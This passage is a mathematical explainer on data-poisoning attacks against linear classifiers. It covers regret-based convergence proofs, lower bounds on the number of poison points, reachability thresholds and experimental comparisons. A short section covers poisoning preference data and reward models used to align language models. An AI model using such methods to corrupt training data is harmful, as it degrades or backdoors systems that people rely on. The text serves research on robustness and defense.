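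The next job is to show that the victim's regret grows slowly. Saha, Jain and Tewari (2012), in *The Interplay Between Stability and Regret in Online Learning*, do this by way of an imaginary learner that sees one round ahead and plays $\theta_{t+1}$ in round $t$. That learner never has positive regret. The model $\theta_{T+1}$ has the lowest total over all the rounds. On the rounds before $T$, $\theta_T$ does at least as well, so using it there cannot raise the total, and the same swap works all the way back to round 0. If the real learner starts from the clean model, its regret is then at most

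$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f_t(\theta_t)-f_t(\theta_{t+1})\big],$$

which adds up how much each retraining improves the fit to the newest poison point.

These improvements shrink as data accumulates. Take the usual penalty, $R(\theta)=\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$. The total through round $t$ then contains $n+t$ copies of $\lambda R$, so moving a distance $d$ away from its minimum raises it by at least $\tfrac12\lambda(n+t)d^2$. (A function that curves upward at least this fast is called strongly convex.) The total through round $t-1$ has the same property with $n+t-1$ copies. Since $\theta_{t+1}$ minimizes the first total and $\theta_t$ the second, adding the two inequalities gives

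$$f_t(\theta_t)-f_t(\theta_{t+1})\;\ge\;\lambda\big(n+t-\tfrac12\big)\,\|\theta_t-\theta_{t+1}\|^2.$$

If $G$ is the steepest slope of $f_t$ among the models involved, the left side is also at most $G\|\theta_t-\theta_{t+1}\|$. One retraining can therefore move the model by at most $G/[\lambda(n+t-\tfrac12)]$, and improve the fit by at most $G$ times that. Summing over $T$ rounds, the regret is at most

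$$\alpha(T)=\frac{G^2}{\lambda}\,\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{T}{n}\Big),$$

which grows like $\log T$. Suya and colleagues take their version from McMahan and get the same rate.

Strong convexity is essential because follow-the-leader can do badly without it. Suppose the model is a number $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1, and the losses in successive rounds are $\theta/2$, $-\theta$, $\theta$, $-\theta$ and so on. Follow-the-leader alternates between $-1$ and 1 and has a loss of 1 in every round after the first, while a learner that stayed at 0 would have no loss. The theorem therefore requires either a strongly convex penalty in the victim's training or a loss that is itself strongly convex, as in the ten-point example.

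The attacker's choice of points now turns low regret into closeness. In round $t$ the attacker picked the point with the largest loss gap, so

$$f_t(\theta_t)-f_t(\theta_p)=D(\theta_t,\theta_p)+\lambda\big[R(\theta_t)-R(\theta_p)\big].$$

The target is one of the fixed models against which regret is measured. Moving the round-0 terms to the right-hand side leaves

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big\{D(\theta_t,\theta_p)+\lambda\big[R(\theta_t)-R(\theta_p)\big]\Big\}\;\le\;\alpha(T)+\Delta,$$

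$$\Delta=L(\theta_p;D_c)-L(\theta_c;D_c)+n\lambda\big[R(\theta_p)-R(\theta_c)\big].$$

The constant $\Delta$ is how much worse the target scores than the clean model on the clean data, with the penalty included. It does not depend on the poison.

The penalty difference on the left is a problem because it is negative whenever the current model has smaller parameters than the target. Suya and colleagues remove it with a lemma that, for an attainable target, the expression in braces is at least $\gamma D(\theta_t,\theta_p)$ for some constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For a support vector machine with unrestricted features they find $\gamma\ge 1-\lambda\|\theta_p\|^2$, so a target with $\lambda\|\theta_p\|^2=0.2$ has $\gamma\ge 0.8$. Their general proof assumes that $\gamma$ is strictly positive, but at the edge of what is attainable $\gamma$ can be zero, and then the bound gives no information.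 This can happen, for example, when the target is the model that training returns from endless copies of one extreme point.

The distances over $T$ rounds therefore sum to at most $(\alpha(T)+\Delta)/\gamma$. The smallest of $T$ numbers is no larger than their average, so

$$\min_{1\le t\le T}D(\theta_t,\theta_p)\;\le\;\frac{\alpha(T)+\Delta}{\gamma\,T}.$$

The numerator grows like $\log T$ and the denominator like $T$, so the gap shrinks like $(\log T)/T$.

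In the ten-point example, $\gamma=1$, $\Delta=1.25$ and the loss's own curvature of 1 replaces $\lambda$. The slope $G$ is at most 1 and the regret bound is $\ln 2$, so after ten rounds the formula gives a bound of 0.19. The ten models the attack trained had an average distance of 0.14, and the best of them had a distance of 0.014. Most of the gap between the bound and the best distance comes from the last step of the proof, which replaces the best distance with the average.

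### Reading the theorem exactly

The proof shows only that some model trained during the attack is close to the target, although the theorem's wording suggests that the final model, trained on all the poison, is close. The overshoot in the ten-point example shows that the final model can be farther from the target than an earlier one. This matters little to an attacker, because the attack computes the distance at every step, so the attacker can keep the poison up to the best step and discard the rest.

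The formula in the paper's main text also leaves out a term. Its numerator contains the regret and the difference in clean loss, $L(\theta_p;D_c)-L(\theta_c;D_c)$, but the last line of the appendix proof adds $n\lambda[R(\theta_p)-R(\theta_c)]$. The extra term stays constant as $T$ grows, so it changes the formula's value but not the rate. If the target has larger parameters than the clean model, the shorter formula gives a smaller distance than the proof supports. The difference in clean loss can even be negative, because the clean model minimizes loss plus penalty. With the extra term, $\Delta$ is never negative.

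The preprint's abstract gives yet another rate, with the distance "inversely proportional to the square root" of the number of poison points. This is weaker than what the paper proves. At 10,000 points, ignoring constants, an inverse square root gives 0.01 and the theorem's rate gives about 0.0009. The abstract's rate would follow from regret that grows like $\sqrt T$, which is usual for convex losses without strong convexity. Suya and colleagues dropped the sentence from the abstract of the 2021 conference version.

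The logarithm matters less than it seems to. Write $T=\varepsilon n$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poison ratio, and the bound becomes

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\varepsilon}\left[\frac{\Delta}{n}+\frac{G^2}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{\ln(1+\varepsilon)}{n}\right].$$

For a large clean dataset, the second term is close to zero, so the bound is roughly the target's average handicap per clean point divided by the poison ratio. Halving the handicap halves the poison needed for the same guarantee, which is a formal reason to prefer targets that fit the clean data well. The bound can't guarantee at any fixed ratio that the attack reaches the target, because it approaches zero only as $\varepsilon$ grows without limit and the poison far outnumbers the clean data. This is consistent with the finding by Lu and colleagues that some targets are impossible to reach below a certain ratio.

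### Against the KKT attack on digits and dogs

Suya and colleagues compared their attack with the KKT attack on two image datasets, giving both attacks the same target models. MNIST 1–7 has 13,007 training images and 2,163 test images of 784 pixels each. Dogfish, which contains dog and fish images, has 600 test images and represents each image by 2,048 features from a pretrained network. The clean models were 98.5% to 99.1% accurate. The target models, generated with the label-flipping heuristic of Koh and colleagues, had test errors of roughly 5%, 10% and 15% on MNIST 1–7 and 10%, 20% and 30% on Dogfish.

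They ran the greedy attack until its loss-based distance to the target fell below a threshold, then gave the KKT attack the same number of points. In the last two columns, lower accuracy means a more damaging attack.

| Model and dataset | Intended target error | Target's accuracy | Poison points | Accuracy after KKT attack | Accuracy after greedy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, MNIST 1–7 | 5% | 94.0% | 1,737 | 94.3% | 94.6% |
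| | 10% | 88.8% | 5,458 | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| | 15% | 83.3% | 6,192 | 82.7% | 85.9% |
| SVM, Dogfish | 10% | 89.3% | 32 | 90.3% | 89.8% |
| | 20% | 78.3% | 89 | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| | 30% | 67.2% | 169 | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| Logistic, MNIST 1–7 | 5% | 94.7% | 756 | 96.9% | 95.2% |
| | 10% | 89.0% | 2,113 | 96.4% | 90.4% |
| | 15% | 84.5% | 3,907 | 97.1% | 87.1% |
| Logistic, Dogfish | 10% | 89.0% | 62 | 98.8% | 89.0% |
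| | 20% | 79.5% | 120 | 99.5% | 80.7% |
| | 30% | 67.3% | 181 | 99.5% | 72.5% |

On support vector machines, the two attacks perform about equally well, but the KKT attack does clearly better at the 15% target on the digits. This is expected because the KKT attack works best with the hinge loss.

The KKT attack was less steady with smaller budgets. For the same 15% target, using 80% of the points, it left the victim's accuracy at 98.3%, barely below the clean model's, while the greedy attack lowered it to 92.7%. Models with the same accuracy can also have different parameters. With the 10% target, both attacks reduced the digit classifier's accuracy to 90.2%, but only the greedy attack moved the classifier steadily toward the target's parameters as the amount of poison increased.

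The greedy attack does much better than the KKT attack on logistic regression. With the 30% target on Dogfish, it brought accuracy down to 72.5%, while the KKT attack left it at 99.5%. Both attacks face a non-convex search under the logistic loss, but Suya and colleagues found the greedy one much easier to optimize. It searches for one point at a time and retrains the model before the next search, so later points can make up for a mediocre one. The KKT attack chooses all its points in one optimization, so no later step can correct a mistake.

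The greedy attack stopped a few points short of the harder Dogfish targets partly because its thresholds there were loose. It ended when the largest loss gap fell below 2.0 for the support vector machine or 1.0 for logistic regression, compared with 0.1 on the digits. The hardest support vector machine target required a poison ratio of 0.09 on Dogfish and 0.48 on the digits. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, later studied why datasets differ so much. The greedy attack may use more poison than these models require, since on both datasets it used well over the minimum that the original paper could prove necessary.

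Objective-driven attacks did worse than the greedy attack on the digits. At a poison ratio of 0.30, the greedy attack lowered a support vector machine's accuracy to 84.3%, compared with 92.9% for the min–max attack and 96.8% and 97.2% for two gradient-based attacks. At a ratio of 0.05, it led min–max by only 0.8 percentage points. The greedy attack had a specially improved target in this test. Suya and colleagues had to speed up the slowest gradient attack by adding each of its points 100 times, and it still ran for three days.

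Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) compared the greedy and KKT attacks on a much larger scale in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*. They attacked support vector machines on thousands of subpopulations and counted an attack as successful once the model misclassified half the subpopulation. For each target, they ran the greedy attack first, then gave the KKT attack five attempts to succeed with fewer poisoning points. The KKT attack did not produce the smallest successful set in any of the 12,317 cases on synthetic data or the 2,736 on census records. They also ran the greedy attack a second time, aiming at the model induced by the first run. This second run gave the smallest set in 30% of the synthetic cases but in only three of the census cases, and Rose and colleagues do not know why the two differ.

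### A trial on neural networks

The theorem does not apply to neural networks, because their loss is not convex, but Suya and colleagues still tried the attack on a small three-layer network. They aimed to make it classify the digit 1 as a 7. Their baseline was random label flipping, which is a weak attack.

The first obstacle was that the same amount of poison did widely varying damage, depending on the network's initial weights, the batch size and the order of the batches. The researchers therefore trained on the whole dataset at once and used the same initial weights for the target and for every retraining. The attack still failed. The loss gap dropped sharply within a few steps, but accuracy on the digit 1 fell by less than 2% even at a poison ratio of 0.55. They do not know why, but suspect a mismatch between the loss function and the attacker's goal. It may also matter that the search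 is non-convex, so finding a small gap does not rule out a much larger one at a point the search never visited.

The attack worked once it was restricted to real images instead of generating its own. With the data split in half, the model was trained on one half and the attack could use only mislabeled images from the other. When the initial weights were known, the attack beat random label flipping by a wide margin. When they were unknown, it still did better, but the results varied a lot across ten random seeds. Selecting which real images to mislabel is a much narrower task than building poison points from scratch.

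On convolutional networks, the standard design for images, accuracy was erratic even with the restricted attack, although the loss gap shrank smoothly. When Lu and colleagues later attacked larger networks, they built on the KKT attack's gradient equation instead of the greedy search.

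## The minimum number of poison points a target requires

If the greedy attack uses 1,866 poison points to reach a model, a cleverer attack might need only 500. Suya and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of poison points needed to produce the target exactly. The bound holds for any attacker who only adds points, however much computing power they have.

### The theorem and its proof

Training returns the model with the lowest total of loss and penalty. Suppose some comparison model $\theta$ has a lower total than the target $\theta_p$ on the clean data. The poison has to make up the difference, and each point can make up only so much. The number of poison points is therefore at least

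$$z(\theta)=\frac{L(\theta_p;D_c)-L(\theta;D_c)+n\lambda\,[R(\theta_p)-R(\theta)]}{D(\theta,\theta_p)+\lambda\,[R(\theta)-R(\theta_p)]}.$$

The numerator is how much worse the target scores than $\theta$ on the clean data, with the penalty included. The denominator is the most that one poison point can reduce this gap. It equals the loss-based distance from $\theta$ to the target plus a penalty term, because each added point also increases the penalty's weight in the total.

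To prove this, suppose that $k$ poison points do produce $\theta_p$. Then no model has a lower total than $\theta_p$ on the combined data, so

$$L(\theta_p;D_c\cup D_p)+(n+k)\lambda R(\theta_p)\;\le\;L(\theta;D_c\cup D_p)+(n+k)\lambda R(\theta).$$

Moving the clean terms to the left and the poison terms to the right makes the left side the numerator of $z(\theta)$. The right side is a sum over the $k$ poison points of $\ell(\theta;x,y)-\ell(\theta_p;x,y)+\lambda[R(\theta)-R(\theta_p)]$, and none of these terms exceeds the denominator of $z(\theta)$. The numerator is therefore at most $k$ times the denominator, and dividing gives $k\ge z(\theta)$.

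The denominator must be positive, and it is for any attainable target. An attainable target is the unique best model for some dataset, so with the penalty included, $\theta$ must score worse than the target on at least one point of that dataset.

Every comparison model gives a valid bound, so the best bound is the largest, $\sup_\theta z(\theta)$. The clean model is an obvious first choice because it maximizes the numerator, which then equals $\Delta$, the constant in the convergence proof. But the clean model tends to be far from the target, which makes the denominator large. A model between the two often gives a higher bound.

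### The ten clean points again

In the earlier example with ten clean points at 0, allowed values from $-1$ to 1 and a target of 0.5, the numerator is $5(0.5-\theta)(0.5+\theta)$ for a comparison model below the target. The denominator is $(0.5-\theta)(1.5-\theta)/2$, so the bound is

$$z(\theta)=\frac{10\,(0.5+\theta)}{1.5-\theta}.$$

The clean model, $\theta=0$, gives a bound of 3.3. A comparison model at $\theta=0.4$ gives 8.2, and the bound tends to 10 as $\theta$ approaches 0.5. This limit matches the minimum of ten points calculated earlier from the gradients.

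This agreement is not special to the example. For a comparison model very close to the target, the ratio depends only on slopes. It divides the clean data's pull away from the target, in one direction, by the strongest opposing pull of any single allowed point. Now suppose that the loss is convex, the target is attainable and the allowed set is closed and bounded. If $k$ points are too few, the gradient they must supply lies outside the convex set of gradients that $k$ points can supply, and some direction separates the two. A comparison model a short step away in that direction gives a bound above $k$. The supremum therefore equals the smallest amount of poison that works, if fractional copies of points count. (The threshold $\tau$ of Lu and colleagues uses only the direction along $\theta_p$ itself.)

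The bound can also be infinite. If the target is moved to 1, the bound becomes $10(1+\theta)/(1-\theta)$, which grows without limit as $\theta$ approaches 1. An infinite bound is correct here because the average of ten zeros and any finite number of ones is below 1.

### Computing the bound during an attack

Nobody can try every comparison model, so Suya and colleagues use the ones the greedy attack trains anyway. At each step, the attack finds the largest loss gap between its current model and the target, which is the hard part of the denominator to compute. The clean losses and penalties take little extra work. The attacker computes $z(\theta_t)$ at every step and keeps the highest value.

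In the ten-point example, the model after nine additions is 0.474, which gives a lower bound of 9.5 points. The number of points must be whole, so this already proves that the attack needs at least ten.

The attack usually stops slightly short of its target, so comparing the number of poison points it used with the number needed for the original target would be unfair. Suya and colleagues therefore take the model the attack induced as a new target, run the attack again and compute the bound for that model.

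They report no bounds for logistic regression, because the search for the largest loss gap can miss the true maximum in that case. Underestimating the gap makes the denominator too small and the bound too high. In the ten-point example, suppose the comparison model is at 0.4 and the search returned $x=0.8$ instead of $x=1$. The gap would be 0.035 instead of 0.055, and the "bound" would be 12.9, although ten points are enough. Lu and colleagues also object that the bound may be hard to compute even for logistic regression.

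Overestimating the gap would still give a valid lower bound on the number of poison points, but a smaller one. The logistic loss never changes by more than the margin does, so the gap is at most the largest value of $|(\theta-\theta_p)^\top x|$ over the allowed points. This value is easy to find when each feature has a fixed range.

### Bounds against points used

Suya and colleagues compared the bound with the number of points the greedy attack used on support vector machines. The Adult census dataset mentioned earlier has 15,682 training examples, and each of its three low-income clusters has a separate target.

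| Dataset and target | Lower bound | Points used | Bound as share of points used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, cluster 0 | 1,667 | 1,866 | 89% |
| Adult, cluster 1 | 1,831 | 2,097 | 87% |
| Adult, cluster 2 | 1,863 | 2,163 | 86% |
| MNIST 1–7, 5% error | 874 | 1,737 | 50% |
| MNIST 1–7, 10% error | 3,850 | 5,458 | 71% |
| MNIST 1–7, 15% error | 4,904 | 6,192 | 79% |
| Dogfish, 10% error | 15 | 32 | 47% |
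| Dogfish, 20% error | 45 | 89 | 51% |
| Dogfish, 30% error | 83 | 169 | 49% |

On Adult, the greedy attack is close to optimal, since no attack could have produced the same cluster 0 model with 11% fewer points. Whether it is close to optimal on the other two datasets is unclear. The model induced for the 5% target on the digits requires between 874 and 1,737 points, so either up to half the attack's points were unnecessary or the comparison models were poor.

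Suya and colleagues lean toward attributing the gap to the attack. On the digits and Dogfish, the bound peaked in the middle of the run, so more iterations would not have raised it, and they take this as a sign that the bound may already be tight. This is weak evidence, because more iterations only add comparison models along the attack's own path, and the model that gives the highest bound may lie elsewhere. They also computed bounds for the models that the KKT attack induced on the digits and got 856, 4,058 and 5,031, which leaves similar gaps. But they had set the KKT attack's budgets to match the greedy attack's, so these gaps are a poor guide to how many points the KKT models needed.

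The same ambiguity appears in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026), which compares a greedy attack with an upper bound on the possible damage and attributes the gap partly to the attack and partly to the bound. That bound is loose partly because it allows duplicate poison points. The proof above also allows duplicates, since it assigns every poison point the largest possible gain. If the victim removes duplicates, the true minimum could be higher than the proof's lower bound.

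Even a tight lower bound applies only to one exact target model, so a defender cannot treat it as the minimum number of poison points needed to cause similar harm. For cluster 1 on Adult, the bound is 1,831 points, but the greedy attack cut accuracy on the cluster from 100% to 0.7% with only about 1,258. The resulting model differed from the target but did nearly all the same harm.

A lower bound on the number of poison points needed to achieve the attacker's goal would have to cover every model that achieves it. Rose and colleagues approximate this by computing the bound for many target models per subpopulation, with error rates on that subpopulation from 50% to 100%, and taking the lowest. In most cases, the smallest successful attack used about that many points. They conclude that large reductions in the number of points are more likely to come from choosing better targets than from finding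 a better way to reach them. In a few cases, an attack succeeded with fewer points than the lowest bound, so its final model must have differed substantially from every target they had supplied.

### Getting close to the target

An attacker rarely needs the exact target, so Suya and colleagues also give a bound for any model within a loss-based distance $\kappa$ of it. They assume that closeness works in both directions: if a model is within $\kappa$ of the target, then the target is within $c\kappa$ of that model, for some constant $c$. If $R^*$ is the largest value the penalty function $R$ can take, the number of points is at least

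$$\sup_\theta\;\frac{L(\theta_p;D_c)-L(\theta;D_c)-n\lambda R^*-nc\kappa}{D(\theta,\theta_p)+\lambda R^*+c\kappa}.$$

The main text has this formula, but the appendix proof ends with $-c\kappa$ in the denominator. The main text's plus sign is correct. The attacker may stop at any nearby model $\theta'$, and the loss gap between $\theta$ and $\theta'$ is at most the gap between $\theta$ and the target plus the gap between the target and $\theta'$. The second gap can be as large as $c\kappa$, so it has to be added.

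The wrong sign can give a false bound. With the ten clean points and a target of 0.6, 15 poison points reach the target exactly. Here $c=4$ works, and there is no penalty. With $\kappa=0.01$ and a comparison model at 0.5, the numerator is $0.55-0.40=0.15$. The minus sign gives a denominator of 0.005 and a false bound of 30 points just to get near the target. The plus sign gives a denominator of 0.085 and a bound of 1.8. The best comparison model raises this bound to about 4.6, so the attacker needs at least five points, while the true minimum is 14.

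The corrected formula gives a valid but weak lower bound, and the penalty weakens it further. For a support vector machine, the all-zero model has an average hinge loss of 1 and no penalty, so no trained model can have a penalty $\lambda R(\theta)$ above 1. Suya and colleagues suggest using this limit to set $R^*$. But if $\lambda R^*=1$, the numerator is positive only when the target's average clean loss exceeds the comparison model's by more than 1. They note that a tighter limit on how much the penalty can differ between nearby models would help. The figures in the table avoid this problem because they apply the exact theorem to the model the attack produced.

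### Learners trained with differential privacy

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, derive a different kind of minimum. Differential privacy is a guarantee that changing one training record barely changes the probability of any result. A learner achieves it by adding random noise, for example to the training objective or to the finished model. Formally, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of models,

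$$P(\text{model from } D\in S)\;\le\;e^{\eta}\,P(\text{model from } D'\in S).$$

A smaller $\eta$ means stronger privacy. (The usual symbol is $\varepsilon$, which here stands for the poison ratio.)

The attacker knows the training data, the learner and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise actually drawn. They may add, delete or edit up to $k$ records, so the bound covers stronger attackers than Suya's does. They aim to minimize $J$, the average over the noise of a loss such as half the squared distance between the trained model and the target.

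By the definition, one changed record can shrink the probability that the cost exceeds any given level by at most a factor of $e^\eta$. The expected value of a nonnegative cost is the sum (strictly, the integral) of these probabilities over all levels, so it also shrinks by at most $e^\eta$. After $k$ changes the cost is still at least $e^{-k\eta}J(D_c)$. If the clean cost isn't zero, cutting it to $1/s$ of its value therefore requires

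$$k\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\eta}\ln s.$$

With $\eta=0.1$, an attacker must change at least 24 records to cut the expected cost to a tenth. This minimum is the same for a hundred training records or a million, whereas Suya's bound grows with the amount of clean data. For a large dataset, the privacy guarantee alone therefore rules out only very small attacks, and the noise that provides it reduces accuracy.

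Many private learners satisfy only a weaker guarantee, which adds a small constant $\delta$ to the right-hand side of the definition. If the cost never exceeds $\bar C$, the bound becomes

$$k\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{(e^{\eta}-1)J(D_c)\,s+\bar C\delta s}{(e^{\eta}-1)J(D_c)+\bar C\delta s}.$$

This bound stays finite however large $s$ is. With $\eta=0.1$, $\delta=10^{-5}$ and a clean cost of half the maximum, it never exceeds 86 records, so it doesn't rule out reducing the cost to zero with 86 changes.

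Ma and colleagues found that real attacks reduce the cost far less than the bound allows. On 317 synthetic points with $\eta=0.1$, their attack on a private logistic regression reached a cost of 3.43 when it could edit ten points and 1.20 when it could edit all of them. With 317 edits, the bound allows a reduction by a factor of more than 50 trillion. They suggest that their attack may be too weak, or that the bound is loose because it ignores how the victim learns. The second explanation must be at least partly right for learners that add noise to the finished model. The noise randomly shifts the trained model, so its expected squared distance to a fixed target can't fall below the variance of the noise.

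### Newer bounds for other kinds of training

Language models can learn from human preferences, using training examples that each contain a pair of responses and a label for the one a person preferred. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, bound the number of pairs an attacker must add to the training data for direct preference optimization, which trains the model on the pairs without a separate scoring model. They assume a simplified model whose preferences depend linearly on its parameters, and a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ for moving away from the starting parameters $\theta_0$.

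The loss is logistic, so no pair can contribute more than about 0.28 toward balancing the penalty's pull back to $\theta_0$. Reaching $\theta_p$ exactly therefore takes at least $\lambda\|\theta_p-\theta_0\|^2/0.28$ pairs in total. The proof assumes every clean pair helps the attacker as much as possible, so it subtracts the number of clean pairs from this total to get the minimum number of poison pairs. With $\lambda=1$ and a target at distance 10 from $\theta_0$, the total is about 360 pairs. If there are 300 clean pairs, the attacker must add at least 60, but with 400 the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. Nika and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that real targets are often far from the starting model. When there are no clean pairs, they give an attack that matches the bound for a suitable choice of tolerances.

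When attackers flip labels instead of adding data, the minimum can sometimes be computed. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds on the number of label changes needed to alter the classification of a chosen test point. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, choose a target reward model, the part of the training system that scores responses. If only its last, linear layer is trained, the labels affect the model only through a weighted sum of the response pairs' features. Any sets of flips that give the same sum therefore produce the same model, and a standard linear program finds the smallest set that produces the target.

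Suppose four pairs have identical features, and an attack changes two labels in one direction and a third in the other. Two of the changes cancel, so a single flip has the same effect as all three. This reduction is largest when there are many more pairs than features. The calculation is exact only in an idealized setting, in which Kusaka and colleagues let the attacker shift the probability of a label by any fraction and have the victim train on expected labels. A real annotator can only flip whole labels.

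## Which models can be reached: the threshold on the poison ratio

The lower bound of Suya and colleagues is hard to compute for logistic regression. For each target model, Lu and colleagues derive a poison ratio $\tau$, the reachability threshold, which takes a single pass over the clean data to compute. Below $\tau$, no choice of poison points can produce the target. If the attacker can use any feature values, every ratio above $\tau$ is enough to produce it.

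### Reachability as a zero gradient

Let $g_c$ be the average gradient of the loss on the clean data at the target $\theta_p$, and let $g_p$ be the average gradient on the poison at the same target. A target is reachable at the poison ratio $\varepsilon$ if some allowed poison gives

$$g_c+\varepsilon\,g_p=0.$$

The KKT attack tries to solve this equation for a fixed number of poison points. Lu and colleagues ask when a solution exists. They let the poison be any probability distribution over the allowed points, so a point can be included a fractional number of times.

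Let $G$ be the set of all values that $g_p$ could take at the target. Mixing two poison sets gives an average gradient on the line segment between their two averages, so $G$ is convex. The target is reachable exactly when $G$ contains the vector $-g_c/\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ grows, this vector shrinks toward the origin along a fixed line, so $G$ is more likely to contain it.

If a poison ratio is high enough to reach the target model, any higher ratio is too. The attacker can use the extra poison points to add copies of the whole mixed dataset, including the clean points, because the gradients of that dataset at the target already sum to zero.

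If $G$ does not contain the origin, the target is not attainable, meaning that no dataset can produce it, even one made entirely of poison. An attainable target can still be unreachable, because the attacker has to outweigh the clean data that stay in the training set.

The earlier example of estimating an average, with clean data at 0 and allowed values between $-1$ and 1, shows the difference. At a target of 1.2, an allowed point has gradient $1.2-x$, which is between 0.2 and 2.2. Such gradients can't average to zero, so no dataset produces 1.2. For a target $\theta_p$ between 0 and 1, the clean gradient is $\theta_p$ and the strongest opposing gradient is $\theta_p-1$, from a point at $x=1$. The attacker therefore needs $\varepsilon\ge\theta_p/(1-\theta_p)$.

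| Target | Attainable? | Smallest poison ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Yes | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 1 |
| 0.9 | Yes | 9 |
| 1 | Yes, from a dataset of ones | No finite ratio is enough |
| 1.2 | No | No ratio is enough |

### Squared loss has no threshold

With squared loss and unrestricted inputs, a single point's gradient $(\theta^\top x-y)\,x$ can be any vector, so the set $G$ is the whole space. Lu and colleagues conclude that an attacker can reach every target at every positive poison ratio.

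The earlier regression example, in which one point among a hundred reversed a slope from 1 to $-1$, works at any scale. With a million clean points, the clean gradients at the target sum to $-2{,}000{,}000$. One poison point at $x=1{,}000$, $y=-3{,}000$ contributes $(-1{,}000+3{,}000)\times1{,}000=2{,}000{,}000$, which cancels that sum and reverses the slope.

A related concept in robust statistics is the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. For least squares, it is zero. Lu and colleagues' result is more specific, since the attacker can also choose exactly where the estimate ends up. In their test on a small synthetic dataset, the fitted line matched the target at every poison ratio, and the poison points lay farther from the clean data when there were fewer of them.

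### The logistic threshold

Under the logistic loss, a point with margin $m$ at the target has the gradient $-y\,x/(1+e^m)$. Because $y\,\theta_p^\top x=m$, the inner product of this gradient with the target depends only on the margin:

$$\theta_p^\top\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_p;x,y)=-\frac{m}{1+e^m}.$$

If this number is positive, training on the point would shorten $\theta_p$ and make the model less confident; if it is negative, training would lengthen $\theta_p$. The shortening effect has no upper limit for points that the target misclassifies. At a margin of $-100$, for example, the value is about 100. The lengthening effect is limited because $m/(1+e^m)$ rises and then falls as $m$ grows, which also hampers the KKT attack.

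The strongest lengthening occurs where $m/(1+e^m)$ peaks. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(m-1)e^m=1$, and dividing by $e$ gives

$$(m-1)\,e^{m-1}=\frac1e.$$

Lambert's $W$ function solves equations of this kind. For positive $z$, $W(z)$ is the number $w$ for which $we^w=z$. The peak is therefore at $m=1+W(1/e)\approx1.278$. Since $e^m=1/(m-1)$ there, the height of the peak simplifies to $m-1=W(1/e)\approx0.278$. The target model gives the label of a point at the peak a probability of about 78%.

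Now take the inner product of the reachability equation with $\theta_p$. The clean data contribute $q=\theta_p^\top g_c$, and the poison contributes at least $-0.278\,\varepsilon$. The two can cancel only if

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\tau=\max\left\{\frac{\theta_p^\top g_c}{W(1/e)},\,0\right\}.$$

This calculation checks only one direction, the direction of $\theta_p$ itself. With unrestricted features, that is enough. The attacker places all the poison at one location, $x=\alpha g_c$, with the label $+1$. The poison gradient is then parallel to $g_c$, so if it cancels the clean gradient along $\theta_p$, it cancels it in every other direction too. Substituting this point into the reachability equation and writing $t=\alpha q$ gives

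$$\varepsilon\,\frac{t}{1+e^t}=q.$$

For positive $q$, the maximum of the left side is $0.278\,\varepsilon$, so a solution exists exactly when $\varepsilon\ge\tau$. If $q$ is negative, then for every positive ratio $\varepsilon$ some $\alpha$ works, and a single poison point can be enough. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this $\alpha$ grows roughly like $1/\varepsilon$, so the point lies farther out.

Koh and colleagues had shown that if a working poison exists, two distinct poison points are enough. The threshold determines when one exists.

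Lu and colleagues checked the formula on a two-dimensional dataset based on the logical OR function, with 200 points in four tight groups. Logistic regression classifies every point correctly. They chose a grid of target models that misclassify every point and attacked with Gradient Canceling, which searches for poison by gradient descent on the reachability equation. The attack brought accuracy from 100% to 0% only when the poison ratio reached the target's $\tau$. On a ten-dimensional dataset, it needed a ratio somewhat higher than $\tau$. They think the search is harder in more dimensions, which would make the gap a shortcoming of the attack and not of the formula.

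### Other losses

The same argument covers any loss that depends on the features only through $\theta^\top x$. Only the maximum that one point can contribute toward lengthening the target changes with the loss.

| Loss | Largest contribution per point | Threshold when $q>0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | Unlimited | None |
| Hinge | 1, at a margin of 1 | $q$ |
| Exponential (used in AdaBoost) | $1/e\approx0.368$, at a margin of 1 | $q/0.368$ |
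| Logistic | 0.278, at a margin of 1.278 | $q/0.278$ |

The last column doesn't rank the losses by safety, because $q$ is computed from each loss's own gradient and so differs from row to row.

Lu and colleagues also construct a loss for which the largest contribution is zero. This loss, a smoothed version of the perceptron loss, is zero for every correctly classified point and positive for every misclassified one. An attacker can then reach any target that classifies all the clean data correctly, but no amount of poison will let them reach one that misclassifies even one clean point.

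This defense is imperfect because training can always return the all-zero model, which has zero loss on every dataset but makes no predictions. Any other model that training returns must also have zero loss, so it can't misclassify a clean point. Lu and colleagues note that the loss may not be sensible in practice, because it is flat at a margin of zero. Losses that slope downward there, as the standard ones do, usually have a threshold between the two extremes.

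### Three points and a doubled model

In a dataset of three points, small enough to check by hand, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$ are positive and $(0,1)$ is negative. The second coordinate is always 1, so the second weight acts as an intercept. Logistic regression without a penalty returns the weights $(0,\ln2)$, which give every point a two-thirds probability of being positive, the same as the share of positives in the data. This model classifies all three points as positive and gets two of them right.

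Suppose the attacker wants to double these weights, to $(0,2\ln2)$. Every point is still classified as positive, now with a probability of 4/5. The clean gradients at this target sum to

$$-\tfrac15\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}-\tfrac15\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac45\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\2/5\end{pmatrix},$$

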